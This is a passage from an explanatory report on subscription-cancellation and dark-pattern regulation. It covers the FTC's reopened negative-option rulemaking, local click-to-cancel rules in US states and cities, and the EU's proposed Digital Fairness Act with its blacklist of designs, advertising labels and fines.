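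The ruling brought back a 1973 regulation written for mail-order book and record clubs. The FTC had estimated that it covered only 25 sellers. In March 2026 the agency asked for public comments on a new rule, reporting that complaints about subscriptions had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. Some of the increase may reflect the growing number of subscriptions. ZwillGen's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* predicts that a new rule will probably take years, and the FTC had apparently not proposed a text by early December.

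States and cities have moved faster. *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US* (Williams, 2026) describes the spread of local cancellation rules. New York City announced its own in July (Bode, *click to cancel*). Companies that sell nationwide may adopt the strictest version everywhere, or show different pages in different places, as some European websites already do with cookie banners.

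The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, is the most ambitious proposal. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), its ban on dark patterns would cover every business that deals with consumers through an online interface, whereas the Digital Services Act's ban covers only online platforms. The proposal would prohibit designs that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", so regulators would not have to prove intent.

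Besides this general ban, the proposal has an annex of specific designs that would always be illegal. Euronews reports in *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) that a leaked draft listed ten. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation, so it could respond when companies find a design that the list doesn't cover. Influencers would have to label each paid post with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", so they couldn't test vaguer terms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal also includes an off switch for subscriptions and addictive features.

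Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A company that used the required word "advertisement" but chose a nearly invisible version through testing could violate this article even if no rule set a type size. Companies could not be sure how faint is too faint, so the article would bring back some of the uncertainty Hurwitz warns about.

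Sibony and colleagues welcome the Commission's power to update the list but think it should also cover unfair offline practices. In cases that affect much of the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply 12 months after it becomes law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes that as a short time for redesigning so many interfaces. Many companies would probably choose their new pages by running A/B tests that target sign-ups or consent, unless the final law or a regulator sets a different metric.
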